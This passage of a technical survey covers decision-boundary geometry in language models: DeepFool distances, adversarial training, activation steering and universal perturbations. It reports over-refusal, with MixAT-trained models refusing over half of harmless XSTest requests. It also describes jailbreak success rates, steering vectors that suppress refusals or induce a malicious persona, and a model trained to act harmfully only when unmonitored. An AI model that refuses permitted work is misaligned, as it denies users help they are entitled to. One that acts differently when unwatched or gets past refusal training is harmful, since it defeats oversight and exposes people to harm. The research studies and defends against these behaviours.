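Fine-tuning a model on 1,000 synthetic classification tasks made its boundaries smoother, provided that the training changed the attention layers or the embeddings and not just the output layer. Fine-tuning on the examples from the prompt did not help. After training only on tasks with straight boundaries, Llama-3-8B also improved on curved boundaries and on tasks with three or four classes. Zhao and colleagues also trained small transformers of 0.1 to 9.7 million parameters from scratch, and these learned smooth boundaries too.

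The researchers found the grid points where the model was least certain, picked some that were far apart, and added them to the prompt with correct labels. This required no training and gave smoother boundaries and higher accuracy than adding random points. The labels came from another classifier that already solved the task perfectly, so the method needs a reliable source of labels.

These maps are only indirect evidence about embeddings. Changing 34 to 35 on the grid can swap one token for another, which changes the embedding abruptly, so a boundary that looks jagged on the grid could still be smooth in the embedding space between tokens. For tasks such as film-review sentiment, Zhao and colleagues reduced each text to two coordinates and put those in the prompt, so the model never read the text. The models are also at least two years old.

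If boundaries in embedding space are similarly patchy, DeepFool may stop in a small patch of No surrounded by Yes. The distance would still be a valid upper bound, but it wouldn't show the size of the patch. A simple check is to keep going in the same direction beyond the crossing and see how soon the original answer returns.

### Margins under ordinary noise

A short distance to the boundary doesn't mean that ordinary noise will change the answer, because DeepFool looks for the most damaging direction and random noise rarely points that way. For a prompt represented by 23,040 numbers, a random change of length L typically has a component of about L/152 along the gradient. If the prompt is 0.4 from a flat boundary, a random change would need a length of about 61 for its typical component along the gradient to match that distance.

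However, noise with mean zero can also shift the average margin if the margin is curved, whereas its effects cancel out on average if the margin is linear. For example, the earlier function f = x₁² + x₂ − 3 equals −2 at the point (1, 0). Adding independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 to both numbers raises the average of f to −1.75, because squaring makes increases in x₁ change f more than equal decreases do.

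Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, call this shift perturbation-induced bias. They point out that a prompt's distance to the boundary can be misleading if its rewordings cluster around a different point. If the original prompt has a margin of 1.5, the margins of its rewordings could average 0.1 or 3.

Researchers tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B on classification tasks in which the first output token determines the answer. They made 200 altered versions of each example, using changes that are harmless to a human reader, such as different prompt formats, typing errors and lookalike characters. To correct for these changes, they subtracted a constant from a logit, which moves the decision threshold. In some tasks, the changes lowered accuracy and the correction could recover part of the loss. In others, the correction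 did not help, or the changes themselves improved accuracy.

The main tests covered only tasks where the changes lowered accuracy by more than 1%, so they don't show how common such losses are. If the model's output never changes by more than γ per unit of distance, the average shift can't exceed γ times the average length of the noise, so reducing γ far enough must shrink the shift. Zhou and colleagues' claim that no reduction in steepness can restore robustness when the shift is large is therefore too strong.

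### Distance and curvature in image networks

The most detailed measurements of boundary shape come from image classifiers. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, studied ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the nearest boundary crossing, then for the nearest crossing at a right angle to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also sampled random directions between these and located the boundary along each.

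The distance to the boundary grew slowly as Paiton and colleagues added directions. An image's nearest crossing was therefore one of many at similar distances, and the boundary usually stayed close between them. If prompts behave the same way, DeepFool could miss the shortest direction and still give a useful estimate of the distance. Paiton and colleagues only counted crossings at which every pixel was within its valid range, a limit that embeddings don't have. On the ordinary network, as few as 40% of the sampled directions had such a crossing, so the reported distances probably make the boundary look closer than it is on average.

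Curvature determines how well DeepFool's flat approximation works. The boundary was more curved in directions that led to nearby crossings than in random directions, so the approximation is least accurate in the directions DeepFool uses. Adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, moved the boundary further away and flattened it. This training affected distance and curvature much more than the network's design or test accuracy did. Flatter boundaries should make DeepFool more accurate. The earlier ImageNet results fit this, since SuperDeepFool shortened DeepFool's perturbations by a smaller proportion on the network trained to resist attacks.

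In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) measured the size of the boundary instead of its distance from particular images. They sampled random points and used FGSM to estimate what share lay within a small distance of the boundary. When that distance is small enough, the share is roughly proportional to the boundary's surface area. On three image datasets, convolutional networks with smaller boundaries classified new images more accurately. For fully connected networks, the relationship varied between datasets.

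They also found that far from the boundary, in networks trained for too long, many gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, leaving FGSM no direction to follow. This may partly result from using the gradient of the loss. With two possible answers, that gradient is the margin's gradient divided by 1 + e^f, where f is the margin, so at a margin of 20 it is about 500 million times smaller. DeepFool uses the margin's own gradient, which needn't vanish when the model is confident.

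### How adversarial training moves the boundary

Adversarial training nests an inner search for the worst change inside the adjustment of the weights, as in the work of Mądry and colleagues described earlier:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to input x, ε is the maximum length of δ, y is the desired answer, L is the loss and θ is the weights. If training succeeds, the attack no longer finds a crossing within ε of the training examples, though a stronger attack might.

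For a language model, the inner search can change either the embeddings or the words. Embedding changes are fast to compute, but the resulting vectors generally match no text. Finding good rewordings can take a lot of computation. *MIXAT* (2025) combines the two to train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In half of the training batches on average, its method, MixAT, rewords each request and then perturbs the embeddings of the new wording, so the search can reach regions that a small change to the original would miss. In the other batches, it perturbs the embeddings of the original request.

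The paper tested each model on 40 harmful requests, made both directly and with six kinds of attack. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one attempt got a harmful answer.

| Model | Before | Embedding changes only | Rewordings only | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85% | 15% |
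| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

With only 40 requests, each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The rate for Zephyr-7B is 12.5% in the paper's text but 15% in its table, and the rate for Llama-3-8B isn't below the 20% claimed in the abstract. MixAT's advantage over both single methods is far larger than these discrepancies. A variant that alternated between embedding changes and rewordings, without combining them, had rates of 22.5% on Zephyr-7B and 37.5% on Llama-3-8B.

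The training also made the models refuse many harmless requests. The next table compares each model before and after MixAT on MMLU and on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect excessive refusal. The last column gives the estimated cost of MixAT, then the cost of training on embedding changes only.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | Harmless requests answered | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
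| Zephyr-7B | 56.2% → 55.8% | 98.8% → 74.0% | $11 / $20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.8% → 59.1% | 98.0% → 40.0% | $22 / $32 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.7% → 75.6% | 99.2% → 40.4% | $30 / $57 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.1% → 80.7% | 98.8% → 47.2% | $53 / $113 |

MixAT was cheaper because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760. Each step took longer, about 48 seconds compared with 32 on Zephyr-7B.

MMLU accuracy hardly changed, but three of the four models refused more than half of the harmless requests. Moving the boundary away from harmful requests had pushed it past many harmless ones. An evaluation therefore has to check prompts on both sides of the boundary, because an increase in the average distance for one group does not by itself show that a model has improved.

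The boundary also moves during training, so attacks become outdated. When the researchers generated all the attacks in advance on the original model, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B.

*MIXAT* reports success rates, not distances, so it gives only indirect evidence about where the boundary lies. But its results suggest caution about distances measured in embedding space. Training on embedding changes alone is meant to make the model refuse throughout a region around each request, yet real rewordings still succeeded for most requests.

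### From distance to robustness

Even when distances are exact, which of two prompts looks more robust can depend on the norm. Suppose both have a margin of 2, with gradients of (3, 4) and (0, 5.5). Under the Euclidean norm, their distances are 0.40 and 0.36, so the first prompt is further from the boundary. Under the max norm, the distances are 0.29 and 0.36, so the second is further.

The units of distance are also partly arbitrary. If we multiply a model's final activations by ten and divide its unembedding weights by ten, every logit stays the same, but distances between activations become ten times as long. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) avoids this by fixing the length of the final vector at 1 and limiting the length of each token's output weights to 1. A change of τ times the vector's length can then move a logit by at most βτ, where β is the inverse temperature,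 and the margin between two tokens by at most 2βτ. With β = 20, a margin of 4 guarantees that no change smaller than 10% of the vector's length will flip the answer. This guarantee applies only to changes in the final vector, because a small change to the prompt's embeddings may grow as it passes through the layers.

No choice of norm or units turns embedding distance into distance in meaning. A careful paraphrase may lie far from the original, while words with opposite meanings can be close neighbours, as noted earlier. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures meaning more directly, for models that label an image by comparing its embedding with those of text labels. It follows a curved path that represents one change in meaning and describes how far the change has gone by an angle φ. Along this path, the margin between two labels is

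A cos φ + B sin φ + C

so the crossing has an exact solution. With A = 0.3, B = −0.4 and C = 0.1, the margin starts at 0.4 and reaches zero at about 48 degrees. The result is exact only for the chosen path, and it depends on how well the path represents the intended change. The formula also relies on the simple comparison between image and label embeddings, so it wouldn't hold for the embeddings of a prompt. We could still follow a path between two wordings and compute the margin at each point.

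The nearest boundary point may also not correspond to any text, in which case a user who can only type may be unable to change the model's decision even if the boundary is close.

DeepFool gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, so short distances are stronger evidence than long ones. A crossing at 2.0 doesn't rule out another at 0.3. A model's longer median distance may also be partly due to DeepFool working less well on it, as with the max-pooling networks.

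A direct test would measure the DeepFool distance for a few hundred prompts, reword each prompt many times without changing its meaning, and count how often the decision flips. If prompts with shorter distances flip more often than other prompts with the same margin, distance predicts robustness better than margin alone. No published study appears to have done this with a chat model.

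## Activation steering as a step towards the same boundary

The DeepFool formula can estimate an activation's distance to the decision boundary, just as it does for a prompt's embeddings. Activation steering also moves activations, but usually in a direction computed from averages over many prompts rather than from the gradient of the margin. Steering therefore normally has to move an activation further than the minimal perturbation does to flip the same answer.

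### How a steering vector is made

Most steering vectors are differences between averages. To push a model towards No on the question "Is this review positive?", a researcher could run it on a set of negative reviews and a set of positive ones, record the activation at one layer at the last token of each prompt, and compute

v = (mean activation for negative reviews) − (mean activation for positive reviews)

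*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) calls this method difference-in-means and says it is the most widely used. The version that averages over matched pairs of prompts is called contrastive activation addition. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes a way to automate it. A language model writes P pairs of contrasting prompts and combines each pair with Q questions, which gives P × Q differences to average at every layer.

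The average keeps everything that differs systematically between the two sets. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the sets often differ in length, syntax and answer format as well as in the intended concept. If the negative reviews are longer, part of v will represent length.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) compares difference-in-means with two other ways to find a steering vector. One trains a probe, a linear classifier that tells the two groups apart from their activations, and uses its direction. The other optimises the vector directly. Both difference-in-means and probing produce a vector without testing what the model does when it is added to an activation.

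Researchers usually find the layer and the dose by trial and error. Turner and colleagues added their "Love" minus "Hate" vector at layer 6 with a dose of 5, and an "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at layer 20 with a dose of 10. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, got the best results at layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 of Qwen 3 8B. They added the vector at every token of the prompt and the reply, while Ye and colleagues added it only as the model wrote its reply. Ye and colleagues tried many combinations of layer and dose, reported the best one, and warned that a single setting chosen in advance might do worse.

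A dose of α moves an activation by α times the length of v, so doses from different studies are comparable only if the vectors have the same length. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) scale their vectors to length 1, so the dose equals the distance moved. The formulas below also use vectors of length 1.

### The minimal step for an activation

Let h be the activation at one layer and token position, f(h) the margin that the rest of the model computes from it, and g the gradient of f with respect to h. The DeepFool step is then

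r = −f(h) g / ‖g‖²

Just before the output layer, many models divide the activation by its root-mean-square size s and multiply each entry by a fixed weight. If we hold s fixed, the margin is

f = d·h / s

where d is the Yes column of the unembedding matrix minus the No column, with each entry multiplied by its weight. This function is linear, so the boundary is flat and a single step lands exactly on it. The step removes the part of h that runs along d. When the model recomputes s for the new activation, it divides zero by a different positive number, so the margin stays at zero. This last point fails in models whose normalisation also adds a constant vector.

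A distance measured at this layer provides little information beyond the margin. It equals |f| × s / ‖d‖, and d is the same for every prompt, so two prompts with equal margins can have different distances only if s differs.

At earlier layers the boundary is curved, as it is for embeddings, so the algorithm has to recompute the gradient after each step.

### The dose along a fixed direction

A steering vector fixes the direction in advance and leaves only the dose to choose. Let u be a vector of length 1 at an angle θ to the gradient. If the margin is linear, adding αu changes it by α × ‖g‖ × cos θ. The margin reaches zero when this change equals −f, so the size of the required dose is

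|α| = |f| / (‖g‖ × |cos θ|)

With a margin of 2, a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.25, the required steering dose is 8, whereas a step along the gradient only has to be 2 long. The rest of the steering movement is at right angles to the gradient and doesn't change the margin, though it may change other model behavior. If the cosine has the wrong sign, a positive dose makes the model more certain of its original answer.

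In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a cosine of 0.25 with the gradient is much better than chance. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64, so it would need a dose of about 128.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) measures steerability as the slope of the average margin against the dose. In the linear case, this slope is the average of ‖g‖ × cos θ over the test prompts, so it can't separate the two factors. A slope of 0.5 could come from a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, or from a gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.25. In the second case, less of the dose lies along the gradient.

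Bodin and colleagues derive the same angle formula for a flat boundary and prove that difference-in-means can give the best direction. Their proof assumes that the activations form an ellipsoidal cloud, and that a flat boundary perpendicular to one of the cloud's axes separates the two classes perfectly. Variation perpendicular to that axis then cancels out in the averages, so the difference between the two means is perpendicular to the boundary.

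Real activations may not meet these conditions. Suppose two equally common classes have normal distributions whose means differ by (3, 1), and both have standard deviations of 3 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The best flat boundary is perpendicular to (3/9, 1/1), which has a cosine of 0.6 with the difference in means. Steering along that difference therefore takes a step 1.67 times as long as the shortest one that reaches the boundary. The boundary that best separates two sets of examples may also differ from the one where the model changes its answer.

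Bodin and colleagues argue from their theorem that vectors built from a model's own fine-tuning data should steer it best. Their results only partly support this. They built vectors from seven safety datasets, including three from the training data of Tülu-3-8B. They scored each vector by the share of prompts on which it could flip the model's decision at some steering strength, averaged over steering towards refusal and away from it. On Tülu, the three vectors scored about 6.6 percentage points higher than the other four on average. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not known to have trained on any of the seven datasets, the same three scored 9.0 points higher. The three datasets may simply provide better contrast for building vectors in any similar model.

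### How far the linear picture holds

The angle formula is reliable only while the effect of the vector stays proportional to the dose. A LessWrong post of 2026, *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, derives a limit for this range. It expands the model's next-token loss along the steering direction and compares the linear term with the next two. Let a, b and c be the sizes of the first, second and third derivatives, and let t be the tolerance. The limit is the dose at which

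bα²/2 + cα³/6 = t × aα

and solving for α gives

α = [−3b + √(9b² + 24act)] / (2c)

With the post's default tolerance of 0.5, the two higher terms may total at most half of the linear one. If a = 1, b = 0.8 and c = 0.6, the largest allowed dose is 1. At a dose of 2, the higher terms are 1.2 times as large as the linear term. The formula ignores derivatives beyond the third, so it is not a guarantee.

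The post tests this limit on eight small models, six of them transformers, with 120 inputs per model and seven methods for finding a direction. The correlation between the predicted and measured limits ranged from 0.49 to 0.80 across models, counting only inputs for which the post could determine the limit. At a dose of 1, which the post treats as the usual choice, the linear description failed on 92% of inputs in the median combination of model, layer and method.

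A related test used attribution patching, which multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing that activation. The estimates captured only 23% to 47% of the real effect. A DeepFool step relies on the same linear estimate, so a single step at these layers could be far too long or too short.

However, the post measures the loss, not the margin, and the loss is curved even when the margin is linear. Suppose Yes and No are the only possible answers and Yes leads by a margin f of 2 logits. The loss for Yes is log(1 + e^−f), and putting its derivatives into the formula gives a limit of about 0.9 logits, less than half the way to the boundary. Many of the failures at a dose of 1 may therefore come from the loss function, and the angle formula could work over a wider range than the post suggests. Repeating the test with margins would check this.

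The angle formula also has a version that allows for curvature. For any smooth margin, the total change along a straight path equals the dot product of the displacement and the average gradient along the path. Cheng and colleagues use this to trace how a steering vector works. Their margin is the logit of the steered model's next token minus the logit of the unsteered model's next token, and they average its gradient over ten evenly spaced doses. Replacing g with this average makes the angle formula exact, apart from the error of using only ten points. But the average depends on the dose, so we have to know the dose before we can compute the average.

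Steering can still work beyond the limit where the linear prediction stops being reliable. In the LessWrong post's test of making a model forget certain knowledge, the standard dose was 3 to 54 times the limit, depending on the tolerance. Doses set by the formula removed less of the knowledge and harmed the model's general ability more than the standard dose did.

### The doses at which answers flip

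Bodin and colleagues measured the first-flip dose, the lowest dose at which a model's decision changes. They steered models towards refusing harmless requests by adding the vector at layer 16, at the last prompt token and at every token of the reply. They tried whole-number doses up to 8 and used another language model to judge whether each reply was a refusal. The table gives the median first-flip dose for vectors built from all their data.

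| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Like XSTest, OR-Bench contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, while Alpaca contains ordinary instructions. The ordinary instructions needed the largest doses on both models, as we would expect if they lie further from the boundary between answering and refusing.

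These doses are the closest thing in steering research to DeepFool distances, but the two aren't equivalent. The smallest dose tested was 1, so the typical OR-Bench prompt may flip on Tülu at a much lower dose. Bodin and colleagues call the doses nominal, so it is safer to compare them with one another than to treat them as exact distances. The doses also measure distance along one fixed direction, which can exceed the shortest distance to the boundary. If the boundary were flat and the cosine between that direction and the gradient were 0.25, a first flip at a dose of 5 would put the boundary only 1.25 away, but the paper doesn't report the cosines.

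The decision in this experiment is whether the whole reply counts as a refusal. If the first word determines this, steering has changed only the last prompt token's activation by then, so the dose equals the total change. If the decision comes later, steering has already added the vector at several positions, so the total change is larger than the dose.

### One perturbation for many inputs

In 2017, DeepFool's inventors and a fourth researcher used it to find universal perturbations, single patterns that change an image classifier's answer on most images. The algorithm works as follows:

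1. Start with a vector v of zeros.
2. Take an input and add v to it. If this already changes the answer, go on to the next input.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest further change that flips the answer, and add that change to v.
4. If v is now longer than the permitted maximum, shorten it to that length.
5. Go through the inputs again until v flips a chosen share of them.

An example with two inputs shows how the steps accumulate. Suppose both have a margin of 2, with gradients of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first step gives v = (−2, 0), which lowers the second input's margin to 0.8. The second step adds (−0.48, −0.64) and brings v to (−2.48, −0.64), with a length of 2.56. The shortest vector that takes both inputs to the boundary is (−2, −1), with a length of 2.24, so the shared vector the algorithm finds is not the smallest one.

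A single vector works better for both inputs when their gradients point in similar directions. For two gradients of length 1 at an angle φ and equal margins f, the shortest vector that brings both margins to zero has length f / cos(φ/2). If the second gradient were (−0.6, 0.8), that length would be 4.47. With opposite gradients, no vector could lower both margins.

Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, adapted the idea to text. Because texts vary in length, they added the same vector to the embedding of every token. They used gradient steps to raise the average loss and shortened the vector whenever it exceeded the limit, as PGD does, rather than using DeepFool steps. They tested the method on BERT, a text classifier with the same kind of layers as a chat model.

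On film-review sentiment, a vector of length 0.1 lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 82.3%, and one of length 0.2 lowered it to 58.5%. A random vector of length 0.2 did not lower accuracy, which was 93.1%. On a question-answering task, the longer vector reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 49.9%. If the two labels are about equally common, a vector that pushed every text towards the same answer would also give an accuracy near 50%.

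Embeddings are the activations before the first layer, so adding one vector to all of them is a form of activation steering. Using the same vector for every token can require a larger total change. In the earlier example with "plot" and "thin", the gradients were (0.3, 0.4) and (0, 1.2) and the margin was 1.2. A shared vector depends on the sum of the gradients, (0.3, 1.6), and must have length 0.74 at each token. The total change is 1.04, compared with 0.92 when each token moves along its own gradient.

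Gao and Oates also trained a separate vector for each word in the vocabulary, but this lowered accuracy less than a single shared vector did on all four of their tasks. In principle, separate vectors should do at least as well, since they could all be identical. They were probably less effective because every token in every text helps train the shared vector, while a rare word's vector gets very few updates.

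### Steering vectors from a single example

A steering vector optimised to raise or lower the probability of a chosen reply to one prompt can also work on other prompts. Researchers tested this on a model that others had trained to choose the harmful of two options in fictional scenarios, but only when the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. The best vector was optimised on a single monitored scenario. Adding it changed the model's choice in 93.4% of the monitored test scenarios, and subtracting it changed the choice in 83.4% of the unmonitored ones.

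Those figures are for the best of several vectors, and the results depended heavily on the training prompt, but this is the closest evidence that a direction found from one prompt's gradients can move other prompts across the same boundary. With only two possible answers, the gradient of the rival answer's log-probability is parallel to the gradient of the margin, so the first training step points the same way as a DeepFool step. Training then goes much further than DeepFool would. Some of these vectors had a length of 15, and nobody tried to make them minimal.

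When the same researchers started Gemma 2 2B's reply with the claim that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician, the model usually continued with "Just kidding!" and corrected itself. Their vectors removed such phrases by lowering the logits of a few tokens, but the model still went on to give the correct facts.

Other studies show when one direction fits many prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works better when the differences between individual pairs of activations point in roughly the same direction as their average. *Curveball Steering* (2026) splits one dataset's activations into clusters and finds that the vectors computed for each cluster point well away from the vector for the whole dataset. The problem resembles the one above with two conflicting gradients, although both papers compare activation differences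 rather than gradients.

Steering resembles universal perturbations in that one added vector has to serve many inputs, and it succeeds only where those inputs respond to it in similar ways. But universal perturbations are computed using information about the boundary, which difference-in-means does not use. They are also designed to cause any wrong answer within a strict size limit, while steering is designed to produce a particular behaviour at whatever strength is needed. A steered activation also may not match one produced by any prompt, although *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports that added text can almost perfectly reproduce the effect of a vector that makes a model answer in German.

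### Why a useful direction need not be the gradient

The gradient gives the shortest step for one prompt, but the directions to which a model is most sensitive can be a poor choice for steering across many prompts. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the steering vector, averaged over 12 prompts. They call the 15 directions with the strongest curvature "sharp". Components along these directions made up only about 1% to 5% of the squared length of a contrastive steering vector.

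For a single prompt with two possible answers, the main term of this curvature has only one sharp direction, the gradient of the margin. Averaging over prompts mixes their gradients, so the sharp directions are related to DeepFool's steps but not identical to them. If a prompt's gradient lay entirely within the 15 sharp directions, its cosine with the steering vector could be at most √0.05 ≈ 0.22, and the vector would need at least 4.5 times the minimal dose.

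Azizi and colleagues tested three models on four tasks at three layers each. When they steered with only the sharp part of the vector, the unwanted answer was more probable than the wanted one on 53% to 100% of inputs, and on 60% to 88% in the sentiment task. They describe this as reversing the intended behaviour, though their definition can also count inputs on which the unwanted answer was already more probable before steering. Removing the sharp part improved the models' text in all 25 conditions tested. Their explanation is that the effect of a sharp direction varies erratically between inputs, while a flatter direction has a smaller but more consistent effect.

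The success of steering also depends on which activations are used to build the vector. Ye and colleagues compared several sources on three models, adding the vector the same way each time. Vectors taken from the last token of a prompt that asked for a behaviour succeeded 47.6% of the time, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over answers that showed the behaviour.

Tasks such as giving antonyms separate the two cases more clearly. After the prompt "big", the model must compute "small" before writing it, and activations from just before the answer steered far better than activations that included it. Once the word is there, a probe could easily detect it, but later layers may make little use of that information when choosing the next word. In terms of the angle formula, a direction can separate two groups of activations perfectly and still have a cosine near zero with the gradient.

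Even activations from just before the answer contain a lot that is unrelated to the target, such as the chat format and the question. To steer a model towards mentioning dogs, Ye and colleagues used a prompt with instructions and examples that ended in "I feel less stressed with my". They subtracted the activation for the same final question and unfinished reply without the instructions and examples. On Gemma, average success was 28.8% without subtraction, 60.1% when they subtracted ordinary contrasting examples, and 86.3% with their method. If the unrelated part of a vector is at right angles to the gradient and three times as long as the part along it, the vector's cosine with the gradient is only 0.32. Removing the unrelated part brings the vector closer to the gradient's direction without requiring anyone to compute the gradient.

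Very different vectors can also have the same effect. Cheng and colleagues built steering vectors for refusal in three ways, by difference-in-means and by two kinds of training. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42 (angles of about 65 to 84 degrees). Yet the vectors acted through nearly the same circuits, the connections inside the model that carry their effect to the output. The circuits overlapped by about 90% or more, and the circuit found for one vector accounted for most of the effect of the others.

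Linearisation shows how this is possible. All vectors with the same component along the gradient lower the linearised margin equally, whatever their components in the thousands of other directions. If three vectors each have a cosine of 0.5 with the gradient and their remaining components are orthogonal to one another, the cosine between any two of them is 0.25, which is within the range Cheng and colleagues found. They did not report the angle between their vectors and the gradient, so this is only one possible explanation.

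Their experiments also give evidence about how curved the boundary is. An attention block first computes scores that determine which earlier tokens it draws on, then passes on information from those tokens. When Cheng and colleagues froze the scores at their unsteered values, steering lost only 8.83% of its effect on average, compared with 64% when they froze the information passed on. With fixed scores, an attention block is linear apart from its normalisation, so attention may add little curvature along these vectors. The feed-forward blocks are not linear, and shielding them from the vector's direct effect removed about 45% of the steering effect. These results all concern refusal, and the circuits for judging a film review could differ.

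Flipping an answer with a steering vector doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction to decide. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) sets out stricter tests, such as adding the vector at the size of the changes that occur naturally when the prompt changes, and comparing it with other vectors of the same length, including a random one and one made for a different task. For a Yes-or-No decision, it would also be useful to compare the vector with the DeepFool step at the same layer, because the step's length shows how much of the steering dose was needed to change the decision.

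## Whether a prompt can reproduce a steered activation

Any change to a prompt also changes the model's activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) therefore describes an added instruction as a form of steering that makes its own change to the activation of each token in the reply. But there may be no prompt that produces a given steered activation. This matters when researchers test a model by steering it, because most users can change only the prompt.

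### Why an exact match almost never exists

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) ask in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* whether, for every steered activation, some prompt produces the same activation without steering. A function is surjective if every point in its target space is the output for some input. There are countably many prompts, even with no limit on length, and each produces one activation at a given layer and token position. Together these activations have zero volume in the continuous activation space, so a randomly drawn vector has zero probability of moving one of them exactly onto another.

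Real steering vectors aren't random, because researchers compute them from the model itself. Mishra and colleagues prove that the probability of a match is still zero for difference-in-means vectors if each of the two contrasting sets contains at least two prompts. With only one prompt in each set, a match is possible. If v is the last activation of "Love" minus the last activation of "Hate", adding v to the last activation of "Hate" gives exactly the last activation of "Love".

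A vector chosen in this way can always force a match at one token position. By a further theorem, the two sets of activations will then differ at the next position with probability 1. This matters for long replies but less for a Yes-or-No question, because if the match is at the last layer and the last token of the prompt, all the logits are equal too, and the answer needs no further tokens.

The proofs define a function g of the model's weights as the squared distance between the steered activation and the other prompt's natural activation. The two activations match when g is zero. If the network uses suitably smooth operations, g is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, x² − 2 is zero at only two points, so a random x almost surely misses both. Finding one set of weights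 for which g is above zero is therefore enough to show that matches occur only on a set of weights with no volume.

Mishra and colleagues construct these weights by switching off almost the whole network, so that each activation is just an embedding. When the two prompts have the same length but end in different tokens, they give the final tokens perpendicular embeddings e₁ and e₂ and set everything else to zero. A match would then require the steering vector to equal e₂ − e₁, which happens only if every positive prompt ends in the second token and every negative prompt in the first. They handle matches between different token positions in the same way, using the position embeddings. If the prompts differ only before the final token, one attention head copies the difference to the end.

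A model with these weights would be useless, but the proof only requires that they exist. It follows that g is above zero for almost all random starting weights. Mishra and colleagues extend this to trained models using an earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues, which covers any finite number of gradient-descent steps. The theorem for difference-in-means vectors covers one pair of prompts at a time, but there are only countably many pairs, so the probability that any of them matches is still zero.

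### Where the assumptions may fail

The proof needs the network to be smooth in its weights, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, whose routers switch abruptly.

Another assumption is that no position has the same token in every prompt of a contrasting set. Mishra and colleagues say that this holds for all practical sets, but chat prompts usually begin and end with the same formatting markers. This does no harm in the construction with e₁ and e₂, because a final token shared by both sets cancels out of the difference. Prompts that differ only earlier in the text would need a new check.

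The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. An activation made up of 2,048 16-bit numbers can take at most 2^32,768 values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more prompts of 2,100 tokens than that, so some of them must share an activation at the last position. A counting argument therefore can't rule out that some prompt reproduces a steered activation on a real computer, but it gives no reason to expect this for a particular steered activation. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover rounding, and they report similar experimental results for a model with 4-bit weights.

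### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues tested three small chat models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They used one vector that suppresses refusals and another that gives the model a malicious persona, with ten prompts for each.

The main test used SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that reproduces the activation, and moves on to the next position. With natural activations, it recovered the original prompts on all three models, and the correct token's distance from the target activation was close to zero. With steered activations, it failed at the first token every time, because even the nearest token's activation was far from the target.

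When the researchers accepted the nearest token at each position anyway, they usually got the original prompt back, even at high doses, and the model then gave its unsteered reply. Similarly, DeepFool's perturbed embeddings often round back to the original words.

SipIt is a limited test of what prompts can do because it assumes that the new prompt has the same length as the original and matches the steered activations at every position. At the first position, the only candidates are the single tokens of the vocabulary, so a failure there was very likely. That failure is weak evidence about whether a different text could produce a similar activation at the last position, where the model produces its answer.

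The researchers also tried longer prompts, placing up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the request. On Llama, the activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as examples were added. Even so, with 32 or 64 examples Llama refused less often, as it did under steering. The growing distance may partly reflect the length of the added text, since the researchers didn't test unrelated text of the same length. On the other two models, the distance rose slightly and never fell.

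In another test, Llama copied a steered reply word for word when told to, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones.

They also optimised 1 to 15 extra embeddings that didn't have to correspond to real tokens. This failed to reproduce the steered replies too, although the theorem doesn't apply to free embeddings. If each embedding has d numbers, k free embeddings provide k × d numbers to adjust, while an exact match at n positions imposes n × d conditions. Matching one position therefore seems possible in principle, but matching a long reply with a few embeddings doesn't.

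### The same decision from a different activation

A decision depends only on which side of the boundary the activation is on. Suppose an activation just before the output has two numbers. The second is the margin, and a positive margin means Yes. Steering moves a review's activation to (5, −1), which gives No. A prompt with the activation (−3, −0.5) also gives No, although its activation is about 8 units from the steered one. A prompt with the activation (5, 0.2) is only 1.2 units away but gives Yes.

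Some prompt will nearly always give the desired answer. For the review question, a plainly negative review gives No without steering. It is harder to know whether a small rewording of the original review would also give No, and the theorem doesn't cover this.

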